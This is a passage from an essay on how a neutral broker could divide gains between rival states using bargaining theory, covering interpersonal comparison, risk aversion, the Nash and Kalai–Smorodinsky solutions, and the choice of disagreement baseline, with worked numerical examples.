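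In a war, the broker might measure each state's gain in lives saved. Suppose a ceasefire would save 100,000 people on A's side and 20,000 on B's. A would gain five times as much as B from the ceasefire alone, so the egalitarian rule would shift the other terms in favour of B, the state losing fewer people, until the gains were equal. The utilitarian rule would favour whichever terms saved the most people in total. Under either rule, the broker would need to express territory and sanctions in lives, and it is hard to see how it would set the exchange rate.

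Where there is no natural unit, a broker can make one by setting each state's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, much as Peitler's relative utilitarianism does. This gives each state's full range of outcomes the same weight, so a state that would find the field convenient counts as much as one that could not heat its homes without it.

Peitler and Schlag discuss an example of this problem that Pearce published in 2021. A planner must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the planner scales each child's payoffs using only x and y, x wins four to one. If the scale also includes other conceivable outcomes, such as each healthy child dying instead, losing one toy becomes a tiny part of a healthy child's range, and y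 wins.

A broker could likewise scale each state's payoffs over the treaties under negotiation or over a wider set of outcomes that includes blackouts and bankruptcy. The wider set lets the broker take need into account. If the gas field accounted for all of B's range but only half of A's, the utilitarian rule would give B the whole field, as in the last column of the table. But someone has to decide what the wider set contains. Peitler and Schlag object to a related method because a planner who can pick the relevant outcomes could justify nearly any decision. Their own method uses every possible alternative in the setting, but two rival governments would probably disagree about what is possible.

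Another method is to scale the two states' payoffs so that they have equal variance, a measure of how widely payoffs spread around their average. If every division of the field counts equally, A's payoffs have a variance of 1/12 and B's have a variance of 1/18. The broker therefore scales B's payoffs up, and B's share under the utilitarian rule rises from 0.25 to 0.375. But the scaling depends on which divisions the broker considers, so whoever draws up that list can influence the deal. Suppose A's negotiators persuade the broker to consider only divisions that give A at least half. The division the broker had just chosen is still on the list, but B's payoffs now vary more than A's, so the broker scales them down and B's share falls to about 0.19.

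*Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses the parties' rankings of outcomes instead of their original payoff numbers. Its example is the quarrel between the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus in 59 BC, with the same pair of payoff functions as in the division example. A party's score for an outcome is the share of all possible outcomes that it likes no better than that one, and the compromise is the outcome that makes the smaller of the two scores as large as possible. A division that gives A 0.7 of the field scores 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The smaller score is largest at an equal split, however risk-averse B is.

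This result depends on counting every division equally. If the broker gave half the total weight to divisions in which A gets less than a fifth, the compromise would give A a fifth. Echenique and Núñez prove that suitable weights can justify any efficient outcome in which neither party gets its favourite result. They call the method pragmatic and say it does not solve the ethical problem of comparing people's gains.

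Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, derived the weights from the bargaining problem itself. He accepted an outcome only if some set of scaling factors made it both equitable and efficient, where efficient means maximising the total payoff. With two parties, this means the egalitarian and utilitarian rules must agree after rescaling. In the division example, they agree if the broker multiplies A's payoffs by about 0.87. Both rules then give B a third of the field, which is the Nash solution. Rachmilevitch credits the economist John Harsanyi with first showing that such a rescaling exists.

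Shapley's weights do not measure need or anything else outside the bargaining problem. If the broker doubled all of A's utility numbers, A's weight would halve and the agreement would stay the same. The weights therefore could not support or refute a government's claim to greater need.

Publishing the formula would not let governments detect a biased unit either. In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) asked what past divisions of money reveal when nobody observes the parties' payoff functions and every party gets the same fixed amount without a deal. They found that the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules are consistent with exactly the same records. The main requirement for a record to fit these rules is that every party gets more whenever the total is larger. A broker that published its formula but kept its payoff estimates secret would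 therefore be committing itself to very little.

### Whose payoff is it?

These methods all assume that each state has a payoff to scale. Economists' doubts about comparing gains were originally about comparing feelings between people. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. A state has no feelings, so the broker first has to decide what a state's payoff measures.

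The payoffs could describe the government's choices. This fits Nash's model most closely, and a broker could estimate the payoffs by asking ministers which gambles they prefer. But a government is a group of people who disagree. Peitler and Schlag recall Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective one can satisfy a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate. If a cabinet votes on pairs of options, it might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which violates one of Nash's assumptions. An election during the talks could also replace the government and change its payoffs.

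A state's payoff could instead describe the welfare of its citizens. Harsanyi proved that if a society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respect any preference its members all share, its payoff must be a weighted sum of its members' payoffs. As Peitler and Schlag point out, the theorem does not identify the weights. A broker that used citizens' welfare would have to compare citizens with one another before it compared the states, so even the Nash solution would depend on comparisons between people, though only within each state.

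A third possibility is a national interest, such as security or territorial integrity, that might differ from both the cabinet's current wishes and the welfare of present citizens. The government would usually define this interest, so a broker might struggle to tell it from the government's own interests.

Whether the broker uses citizens' or ministers' payoffs affects even the rules that ignore units. Suppose each extra slice of the gas field benefits B's citizens less than the one before, so that their payoff is the square root of B's share, while B's ministers value every slice equally. The Nash solution would give B a third of the field if the broker used the citizens' payoffs and half if it used the ministers'.

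An equal division also depends on whether the broker compares states or people. Suppose State A has 90 million people and State B has 10 million, the field will bring in $100 billion, and a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Equality between states gives each state $50 billion, or about $560 per person in A and $5,000 per person in B. Equality between people gives everyone $1,000, so A gets $90 billion and B gets $10 billion. A broker that promised to equalise gains in welfare would therefore have to say whether it meant total gains or gains per head.

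The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each state half, even if the broker multiplies A's payoffs by nine to reflect its larger population. A weighted Nash rule could account for population by giving A a weight of 0.9, but it would no longer treat the states symmetrically. In the original division example, this rule would leave B with about 5 per cent of the field.

The symmetry axiom therefore favours equality between states over equality between persons. Diplomatic practice offers some support for this, since the United Nations Charter affirms the sovereign equality of its members and each has one vote in the General Assembly. A small state would probably reject a broker that weighted states by population, because it would expect the smaller part of almost every deal. A's government could reply that an equal split gives each of its citizens a ninth of what a citizen of B gets. A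 broker needs both governments' consent, which is a practical reason to start from equality between states, but that consent would not settle whether the deal was fair to the people of A.

### The case for refusing to compare

Any choice of unit can favour one side, so a neutral broker might use none. Rachmilevitch interprets scale invariance as a principle of justice. When payoffs represent willingness to pay, scale invariance and efficiency together imply that a party's share of a good does not depend on how intensely the other party wants it. A state could not claim more of the field just because its rival cared less about it.

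In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti defends the Nash solution on the assumption that there is a fact about whose gain is larger, but that an arbitrator may never be able to discover it. The arbitrator should therefore choose an agreement that would not turn out to be unfair if someone later revealed the right units for comparing gains. Mariotti judges unfairness by the Suppes–Sen principle, which rules out an agreement if both parties would do better under another feasible agreement with its payoffs swapped between them.

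In Mariotti's example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party about 0.78 and the second about 0.69. Another feasible agreement gives them 0.725 and 0.8. Swapping those payoffs gives 0.8 and 0.725, which are both higher than the corresponding Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. If the two parties' units are comparable, an arbitrator who did not care which party got which payoff should prefer the alternative.

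The Nash solution always passes this test, because swapping two payoffs does not change their product. An alternative that beat the Nash solution after a swap would have a larger product, but the Nash solution already has the largest. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant rule passes the test in every problem. This is a good reason for a broker without reliable units to prefer the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the test is weak, because the egalitarian and utilitarian rules also pass it if the units are known, even though they can lead to very different agreements.

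The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* disputes the claim that the Nash solution avoids comparing the two states' gains. In the division example, the solution gives A two thirds of the field. Giving A one more percentage point of the field would increase A's gain by about 1.5 per cent and reduce B's by about 1.5 per cent, and the Nash solution is the division at which these percentages match. It therefore compares the two states by how their payoffs change with their shares. The article argues that this brings comparison in "through a back door" while leaving out more relevant considerations, such as need.

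The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't account for how much worse one state would fare than the other without a deal. Suppose two states share a river. A would use the water to irrigate an export crop, and B would use it as drinking water for its cities. If both governments' choices among gambles imply payoffs proportional to the water they receive, and both get 0 without a deal, both solutions split the river equally. They do so even though A's zero might mean a poor harvest and B's a drought that empties its cities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking makes a similar point with Amartya Sen's example of workers who accept terrible wages because their alternative is starvation.

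Refusing to compare gains therefore disadvantages the needier state, and a broker that presented the refusal as harmless would be misleading. But to measure need, the broker would have to judge claims that both governments had reason to exaggerate.

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, considers a compromise in which comparisons are possible but only approximate. In the division example, if a broker knew the right unit for A to within 10 per cent, the egalitarian rule would give B between 0.35 and 0.41 of the field and the utilitarian rule between 0.21 and 0.31. If the broker could be wrong by a factor of two, the egalitarian range would be 0.17 to 0.61 and the utilitarian range 0.06 to 1. Rough comparisons could justify giving drinking water priority over an export crop, but they would not be precise enough to divide a gas field.

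### A mediator that sees only directions

Governments may find it easier to say which of two drafts they prefer than to answer questions about gambles. But a ranking of the possible deals contains less information than a payoff function, and a rule that depends only on payoffs cannot work from rankings alone. Suppose A's and B's payoffs equal their shares of the field, so that each division gives them (x, 1 − x). Then replace these payoffs with x² for A and 1 − x² for B. Each state ranks the divisions as before, and the available pairs of payoffs are the same, so the rule must choose the same pair in both cases. If it chooses (0.5, 0.5), A gets half of the field in the first case and about 0.71 of it in the second. The division stays the same only if the rule gives one state everything.

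*Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), a later version of Shapley's paper of the same name, concludes that a bargaining theory cannot meet certain minimal requirements if payoffs are purely ordinal, recording only rankings, but can if they are cardinal, so that the differences between them also carry information.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, studied a mediator that learns only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. They proved that no procedure limited to this information can find the Nash solution in every bargaining problem that meets the standard assumptions. They proved the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

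In their example, two parties choose a point x between 0 and 1, which could be the position of a border. Party 1 wants 0 and has a cost of x², party 2 wants 1 and has a cost of (x − 1)², and failure to agree costs each of them 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both at 1/2. If party 1's cost becomes x⁴ instead, it still wants to move towards 0 from every other point, so the mediator receives the same preferred directions as before. But the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. A procedure that uses only these directions and finds 1/2 in the first problem would also return 1/2 in the second, which matches neither solution.

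Giving the directions equal weight is simplest, but in this example they cancel out at every point between 0 and 1. The mediator would stop wherever it started, which would favour whoever chose the opening proposal. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each party's direction by that party's distance from its preferred outcome, a method they call the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). At 0.8, party 1 is 0.8 from its preferred point and party 2 is 0.2 from its own, so the proposal moves towards party 1's preferred point until it reaches 1/2.

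DiBS has been proved to treat the parties symmetrically and to give the same result when payoffs change in ways that preserve each party's rankings. The result is also efficient if the parties' cost functions are smooth and strictly convex, and it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the procedure has only one possible stopping point. In a simulation with ten agents, a transformation that exaggerated the costs of five of them skewed the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes in those five agents' favour but did not affect the DiBS outcome.

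A mediator can estimate the directions by asking each party whether it prefers a nearby proposal, which the party answers with "yes", "no" or "indifferent". An accurate estimate takes more questions when more variables are under negotiation, and the experiments allowed up to 10,000 questions per party at each step. An AI delegate might be able to answer that many, but a foreign minister could not.

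DiBS has two drawbacks for a broker between states. It replaces a common unit of payoff with a common unit of distance between outcomes, and someone has to choose that unit too. The midpoint in kilometres between two proposed borders might be far from the line that divides the disputed population in half, and governments could disagree about which measure to use. DiBS also ignores the disagreement point. If each state most wanted the whole gas field, and A could keep 60 per cent of it without a deal, DiBS would still propose an equal split, and A would refuse.

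## Risk aversion and the weaker party

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on the shape of a payoff function but not on its units. In the division example, B gets a third of the gas field under the Nash solution because its payoff function flattens as its share grows. If B's payoff equalled its share, as A's does, the problem would be symmetric and the two states would split the field equally. Risk aversion therefore lowers B's share from half to a third, even though the proposed treaty contains no gamble.

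### The theorem

In 1981 the economists Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general result: if a more risk-averse party replaces one of the bargainers, it gets less than the party it replaced, and the other bargainer gets more. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates their theorem for both solutions.

The new party is more risk-averse than the old one if it would accept a smaller sure share in place of any given gamble over shares. Equivalently, its payoff function u is more curved at every share, as measured by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′. This coefficient is 0 for A at every share, and 1/(2s) for B when B's share is s. The table shows what happens to B as its payoff function becomes more curved.

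| B's payoff from a share s | Sure share B would take instead of a coin toss for the field | B's share under Nash | B's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of s | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Fourth root of s | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The Nash solution divides the field so that a small shift in the split would raise one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. With both disagreement payoffs at 0, one percentage point of the field changes a party's gain by about u′/u per cent, where u′ is the rate at which its payoff rises with its share. At an equal split, this ratio is 2 for A but only 1 for B, because B's payoff function is curved, so the Nash solution gives A the larger share at which the two ratios are equal.

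The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same effect by a different method. Splitting the field equally would give A 50 per cent of its ideal payoff and B 71 per cent, so the solution gives B less than half the field to equalise the percentages.

In Nash's bargaining model, a party's attitude to gambles can affect a treaty even if the treaty contains none. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, report Roth's explanation that the risk lies in the talks themselves, since they might fail. They object that the model does not include a probability of failure.

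A version of the Nash solution from Ariel Rubinstein and colleagues includes the risk of breakdown. A deal passes their test if, whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get something better, the other would run the same risk to keep the deal. An equal split of the gas field fails because A would accept up to a 9 per cent chance of breakdown to get 55 per cent of the field, while B would accept only about 5 per cent to keep half. When A has two thirds, A would accept up to 4.8 per cent to get 70 per cent of the field, and B would accept up to 5.1 per cent to prevent it, so B would match A's risk. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) also finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, in a model where each side chooses how tough to be and toughness makes breakdown more likely.

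### Caution, poverty and a bad fallback

The usual textbook illustration is a rich person and a poor person who can share a sum of money if they agree on how to divide it. Suppose the sum is $100,000, the poor person has $10,000 and the rich person has $1 million. The Nash solution does not give the poor person less simply because they are poor. If each person values every extra dollar as much as the last, they get $50,000 each.

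Poverty matters when it makes a person more risk-averse about the sum. Suppose a poor person and a rich person have identical tastes, and each one's payoff is the logarithm of their total wealth, so a 10 per cent rise in wealth is worth the same to both. Receiving the whole $50,000 would multiply the poor person's wealth by six but add only 5 per cent to the rich person's. Over that range, the poor person's payoff function is steeply curved and the rich person's is almost straight. The Nash solution therefore gives the poor person only about $19,000, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about $20,000.

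A bad fallback can also reduce a person's share when nobody is risk-averse. Suppose both people again value every dollar equally, but the poor person loses $10,000 if there is no deal. The Nash solution then gives the poor person $45,000. A rich person who faced the same loss would also get $45,000. A state's fallback depends on which baseline the broker chooses, which is a separate question from how cautious the state is.

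### Does Nash penalise the vulnerable?

The charge against the Nash solution is an argument in four steps:

1. Poor parties are more risk-averse than rich ones about the same stakes.
2. The Nash solution gives less to the more risk-averse party.
3. It therefore gives less to poor parties.
4. A fair arbitrator should not give a party less because it is poor.

The first step is plausible for individuals, and the logarithm example shows how it might work. That step is less reliable for states. A wealthy state with a lot to lose from a crisis might be more anxious for a deal than a poor one. The broker may also be measuring the attitudes of ministers, who could be bolder or more cautious than the people they govern.

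Need can even make a state seek risk. Suppose B needs 40 per cent of a shared river to supply its cities. Any smaller share is worth 0 to B, and above 40 per cent its payoff rises linearly to 1 for the whole river. A's payoff equals its share. B would rather toss a coin for the whole river than take a certain half. If the broker considers only definite divisions, the Nash solution gives B 70 per cent of the river. If lotteries are allowed, the solution is a coin toss for the whole river, with a 50 per cent chance of leaving B's cities dry. The Nash solution therefore doesn't consistently penalise need, because it depends on the shape of the payoff function, and need can make a state either risk-averse or risk-seeking.

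The second step is the theorem, which holds only under conditions that negotiations between states may not meet.

The fourth step depends on whether the formula is used to predict or to recommend. The Nash solution may correctly predict that cautious negotiators settle for less, and one can accept that prediction without approving of the outcome. Used as a recommendation, it means B should give up part of the field because B is more afraid that the talks will fail. This is hard to defend if the broker can impose a settlement, because then the talks cannot fail. It is easier to defend if the broker only mediates, since either government can still walk away, and A might do so if it expected more from direct talks. But the fact that A is more likely to accept the proposal doesn't make it fair to B.

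### Which gambles matter

The theorem assumes that one party is more risk-averse about every gamble. Rausser and Simon show that its conclusion can fail if the party is more risk-averse about almost every gamble but not all of them. For a large class of payoff functions, they take any party and construct a second one that is more averse to all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad. The second party gets more than the first against every opponent, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

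Suppose 5 per cent of the gas field is enough to keep B's government in office and gives B 90 per cent of the payoff it would get from the whole field. Above 5 per cent, B's payoff rises in a straight line with its share. Like A, B is indifferent between a coin toss over any two shares in that range and their average, so it doesn't look risk-averse. But it is desperate for a deal and cares little which one it gets. The Nash solution gives it 5 per cent of the field, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 9.5 per cent.

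Rausser and Simon find that only attitudes to bad outcomes matter in the Nash solution. A broker can tell that B will do worse than a risk-neutral state just by knowing that B is more averse to gambles over shares between nothing and a half. Asking a government to choose among gambles over good treaties would therefore not help. The broker would have to ask what chance of complete failure the government would accept, and governments have a reason to bluff about that.

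Loss aversion raises a similar problem. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979 as a tendency to give more weight to falling short of a reference level than to exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose B's payoff equals its share, except that every slice below its reference level counts double. If B's reference level is 30 per cent of the field, the Nash solution gives it 35 per cent, instead of the half it would get without loss aversion. If B's reference level is 70 per cent, because it regards that much of the field as rightfully its own, it still gets half. Every slice up to 70 per cent then counts double, so near the solution B's payoff is simply doubled. This is only a change of units, and the Nash solution does not depend on the units in which payoffs are measured.

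A loss-averse state can do worse with modest expectations than with a large claim. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B about 43 per cent in the first case and 46 per cent in the second, because it also depends on B's payoff from the whole field.

### Risky agreements

The theorem also assumes that no agreement can leave either party worse off than disagreement. In 1982 Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed that the effect can reverse without this assumption. Suppose A and B each already hold a quarter of the gas field and can develop the rest only if they agree to a draw in which the winner takes the whole field. The loser would end up with less than it has now. If both states were risk-neutral, the Nash solution would be a fair draw. If B's payoff is instead the square root of its share, its existing quarter is worth 0.5 to it rather than 0.25, and the Nash solution gives it a 62.5 per cent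 chance of winning. B's caution helps it here because it needs better odds to risk losing its quarter.

Many treaties carry a similar risk. A state might open its market, or give up a weapon, and later find it would have been better off refusing. In such cases a broker using the Nash solution could favour the cautious state.

Volij and Winter show that the result also depends on which theory of risk is used. In the theory they use, which Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, a party values money in proportion to its amount but adjusts the probabilities. A risk-averse party treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were smaller. Yaari's theory therefore separates caution from any tendency to value extra money less as wealth grows, while the standard theory represents both with one curve. If both parties are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, the Nash solution splits the sum equally, however cautious each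 party is. If both like risk, the party that likes it more gets the smaller share.

A broker might struggle to tell which theory fits a government. Suppose B follows Yaari's theory and treats a probability p as if it were p². It would give up a certain half of the field only for at least a 71 per cent chance of the whole, as in the division example. It would give the same answer as under the standard theory to every question that compares a certain share with a chance of the whole field. Yet the Nash solution gives it half the field under Yaari's theory and a third under the standard one. To tell the two apart, the broker could ask for the smallest certain share B would accept instead of a coin toss between half the field and all of it. B would answer 73 per cent under the standard theory and 62.5 per cent under Yaari's.

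Volij and Winter also study talks in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection carries a fixed chance of ending the negotiation. In such talks, risk aversion reduces a party's share under Yaari's theory too. Whether risk aversion reduces a party's share therefore depends partly on whether the talks could collapse.

Greater risk aversion on one side can also hurt the other side. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* describes two parties who each demand the same share, more than half, and wait for the other to concede. Neither knows how risk-averse its opponent is, and more risk-averse people concede sooner. Yet when the two sides come from separate populations, greater risk aversion in one population leaves people in the other worse off.

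### Laboratory evidence

*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes two ways for experimenters to deal with risk attitudes. They can measure them directly, as Roth and his colleagues did to test whether they affect bargaining, or they can design a game in which risk attitudes make no difference. In that game, players divide lottery tickets, and each player's share is their chance of winning a fixed prize. Because there are only two possible outcomes, a player's payoff is their chance of winning, so the Nash solution is an equal split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

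*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) reports three experiments testing the theoretical prediction that the more risk-averse bargainer does worse, unless agreements are lotteries that might turn out worse than disagreement. The results confirmed this only modestly. At the stakes used, risk aversion mattered less than focal points, which are agreements that stand out to both sides.

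Roth describes earlier experiments that illustrate how strong focal points can be. In one, two players bargained over lottery tickets that could win the first player $20 and the second $5. When the second player knew both prizes, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets and a split that gave the first player 20 per cent and the second 80 per cent, so that each would win $4 on average. In one version, a third of the negotiations ended without agreement.

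In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), one player negotiated a fixed payment and the other received whatever was left of a random sum. The players who bore the risk could gain from doing so, and the less risk-averse ones gained most. In the gas-field draw, by contrast, the more cautious state did better.

These experiments support the direction of the effect the theorem predicts better than they support its size. Their stakes were also far smaller than a border or a gas field, so a broker cannot use them to estimate how much a government would lose by being cautious.

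### What a broker could do

The simplest remedy is to ignore risk attitudes and apply the formula to material shares, such as square kilometres or revenue. In the division example, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would then all give B half the field. But the broker would have to choose the material measure, and it would lose information that could make both states better off.

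Suppose the field's revenue is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the states split it equally, B gets 0.25 or 0.75, which B values about as much as a certain 0.47. If A instead guaranteed B 0.48 and kept the rest, A would average 0.52 and both would be better off. A broker that looked only at average shares would count this as a loss for B and might never propose it.

The broker could use risk attitudes to decide which state bears the risk, but not how much each gets on average. In this example, it would give B a certain 0.5 and A the remainder, which averages 0.5. This keeps B from getting less because it is cautious, but A gets none of the benefit from insuring B and could reasonably ask for a larger share in return. The broker would also give up Nash's framework, in which the payoffs alone determine the agreement.

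Switching to the egalitarian rule doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the whole field is worth 1 to each state, the rule gives B only 0.38 of it. In the case of the rich and poor person, the result depends almost entirely on the unit in which the broker measures gains. If it uses dollars, each person gets $50,000. If it uses the logarithm of wealth, the poor person gets about $990 and the rich person the other $99,010, because each becomes 9.9 per cent wealthier. The utilitarian rule, using the same logarithms, gives the poor person all $100,000. A broker that aims to protect poorer states would therefore do better to say so and defend a particular weight for need than to rely on the name of a rule.

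## The disagreement point as a choice of baseline

Apart from the utilitarian rule, every formula discussed so far measures a state's gain relative to its disagreement payoff. A broker therefore has to decide what "no deal" means before it can apply any of them. This choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of formula.

Suppose States A and B dispute a region worth 1 to each, and each state's payoff equals its share. War would give A 0.65 and B 0.15 and would destroy the other 0.2. Every full division of the region adds up to 1, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each state its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so A's share is

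(1 + dA − dB) / 2

The table shows the result for three baselines. In the armed status quo, the states together hold the region but spend 0.2 of its value on their armies.

| Baseline | Payoffs without a deal (A, B) | Award (A, B) | A's gain over war | B's gain over war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for either state | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15 | +0.35 |
| Armed status quo | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.45 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
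| War | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.75, 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In the division example, changing the formula moved B's share by at most 0.13. Here, changing the baseline moves it by 0.25, although the three formulas give the same result at every baseline.

A would refuse the first two awards because it expects more from war. It would accept the third, but that award is so generous only because A has the stronger army. A baseline can therefore be fair without leading to a deal that both states accept, or the reverse.

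### How talks can fail

Nash's model treats disagreement as a single event. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two versions of talks in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because delay makes an agreement worth less to them, and in the other because the talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both versions lead to the Nash solution, but with different disagreement points.

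Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways of failing to agree:

- Impasse: the talks continue indefinitely without a deal.
- Breakdown: an outside event ends the talks.
- Exit: one party leaves and takes its best alternative, known as its outside option.

If the parties settle mainly because delay hurts them, the baseline is what each receives during the impasse. In a wage dispute, this is the income of the firm and the workers during the strike. If they settle mainly because they fear that talks will break down, the baseline is what each would get after the breakdown.

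An outside option does not belong in the baseline. It matters only if it gives a party more than the formula otherwise would, in which case that party gets exactly the value of its option and the other gets the rest. Suppose the formula would give A 0.55. If A could get 0.45 by leaving, B can ignore that option, because A would lose by taking it. If A could get 0.65 by leaving, B has to offer 0.65 but has no reason to offer more.

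The same war can therefore lead to two different awards, depending on how it would start. If the danger is that a border clash will escalate while the diplomats talk, war is a breakdown and A gets 0.75. If war will happen only when A's government decides to start one, it is an outside option. The armed status quo is then the baseline, and A's share rises from 0.55 to 0.65 to match its outside option. B gets 0.35, which is what it already has, so A takes everything that disarming saves.

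Delay and danger can also act together. If both states got nothing during an impasse, the baseline would be the breakdown payoffs multiplied by λ / (λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which accidents end the talks and ρ is the rate at which both states discount the future. If λ were three times ρ, the baseline would be about (0.49, 0.11) and A would get about 0.69. A broker would have to estimate the probability of an accidental war, and A would have a reason to make one look likely.

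The impasse can differ from the status quo before the talks. Suppose the broker first arranges a ceasefire that lets A cut its military spending by 0.1 but leaves B's costs unchanged. The payoffs during the talks become 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B, and the formula gives A 0.60 of the region instead of 0.55, even though both governments regard the truce as a preliminary step.

The rule about outside options depends on the format of the talks. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can instead leave after its own offer is refused, it can threaten that the offer is final. The model then has several equilibria, and the threat works in only some of them. A broker could prevent this tactic by asking both sides to agree not to leave before hearing one more proposal.

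### Threats and the two musicians

In 1953 Nash extended his theory so that the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. Each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail, and the Nash solution then divides the gains over the outcome of the two threats. The game can have more than one equilibrium, but they all lead to the same agreement.

In the war example, A's share depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, so a threat can raise A's share without being carried out, even if acting on it would hurt A. Suppose that, from the armed status quo, A threatens a blockade that would cost A 0.05 and B 0.20. The disagreement payoffs become 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B, and A's share rises from 0.55 to 0.625. If B then threatens to shell A's ports, which would cost B 0.05 and A 0.15, A's share falls to 0.575.

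The theory assumes that each party is bound to carry out its threat. Governments can rarely bind themselves this way, so a broker that treated every announced threat as binding would reward whichever government made the most frightening one.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used threats to define a fair division in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining flats with thin walls, and both can practise only during the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone and, failing that, to have the other play alone. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite recommended that Matthew play on roughly three evenings out of every five and Luke on the rest. Matthew gets more evenings because he tolerates noise better, which makes a failure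 to agree less unpleasant for him.

John Rawls objected to this result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, and that Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable definition of the status quo. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later version of the view, in which the conditions for a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up over a society's history. Rawls was writing about free and equal citizens who share institutions. Showing that a treaty between rival states is unjust whenever it reflects their strength requires a further argument, because such states are not in that position.

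The objection is more persuasive for some advantages than for others. Suppose A's 0.65 came from a second region of its own that it could develop if the talks failed, rather than from an army. A would still be in a strong position, but it would not have hurt anyone to get there. The formulas cannot distinguish the two cases because they use only the payoffs. To exclude threats, a broker would therefore need to know how each state would obtain its disagreement payoff.

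### Removing coercion from the baseline

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier excludes from a party's baseline any holdings it gained by violating his version of John Locke's proviso. The proviso forbids a party to better its own position by worsening another's, compared with how each would fare if the other were absent. For two parties, Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

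Gauthier was arguing against the economist James Buchanan, whose theory of the social contract starts from the distribution that emerges when people plunder one another and defend themselves. To show the problem with this starting point, Gauthier imagined a society of masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on overseers and chains, and the slaves suffer under them. Both groups could gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves agreed to go on serving. But once the chains are gone, the former slaves have no reason to honour terms they accepted only because of the chains.

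Suppose A seized 0.15 of its 0.45 from B by force. Returning it would change the baseline from (0.45, 0.35) to (0.30, 0.50), and the award would be 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. A's share would be far below the 0.75 it gets from a war baseline. The award also depends on which seizure the broker goes back to, since A might reply that B took the same land a century earlier.

Gauthier's test is also difficult to apply to a disputed territory. Each state would have the whole region if the other were absent, so the test suggests a baseline of 1 for both, which is impossible. The test works better when ownership is settled before the coercion begins than when the states disagree about who owned the land in the first place.

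Brian Barry discussed Braithwaite's musicians in *Theories of Justice* (1989) and used bargaining theory to separate two ideas of justice. Under justice as mutual advantage, the right terms are the ones self-interested parties would accept given what each could do without a deal, so threats affect the terms. Under justice as impartiality, the right terms are the ones people could reasonably accept without relying on their bargaining strength. A broker that uses a war baseline adopts the first idea and should say so if it calls the resulting treaty even-handed. Barry also noted that terms based on mutual advantage lose their justification for a party once the balance of power moves in its favour.

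### Legal rights and existing possessions

A broker might start from existing possessions to avoid arguments over the baseline, but this choice also needs a defence, because treating the status quo as neutral is itself a position. Existing possessions are easier to observe than war payoffs, and a broker that leaves them alone seems to take no side. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the assumption that the status quo is neutral, which he called "status quo neutrality". His main example was *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In his reading, the court treated existing market arrangements as natural and the limit as interference, although property and contract law had helped to create those arrangements.

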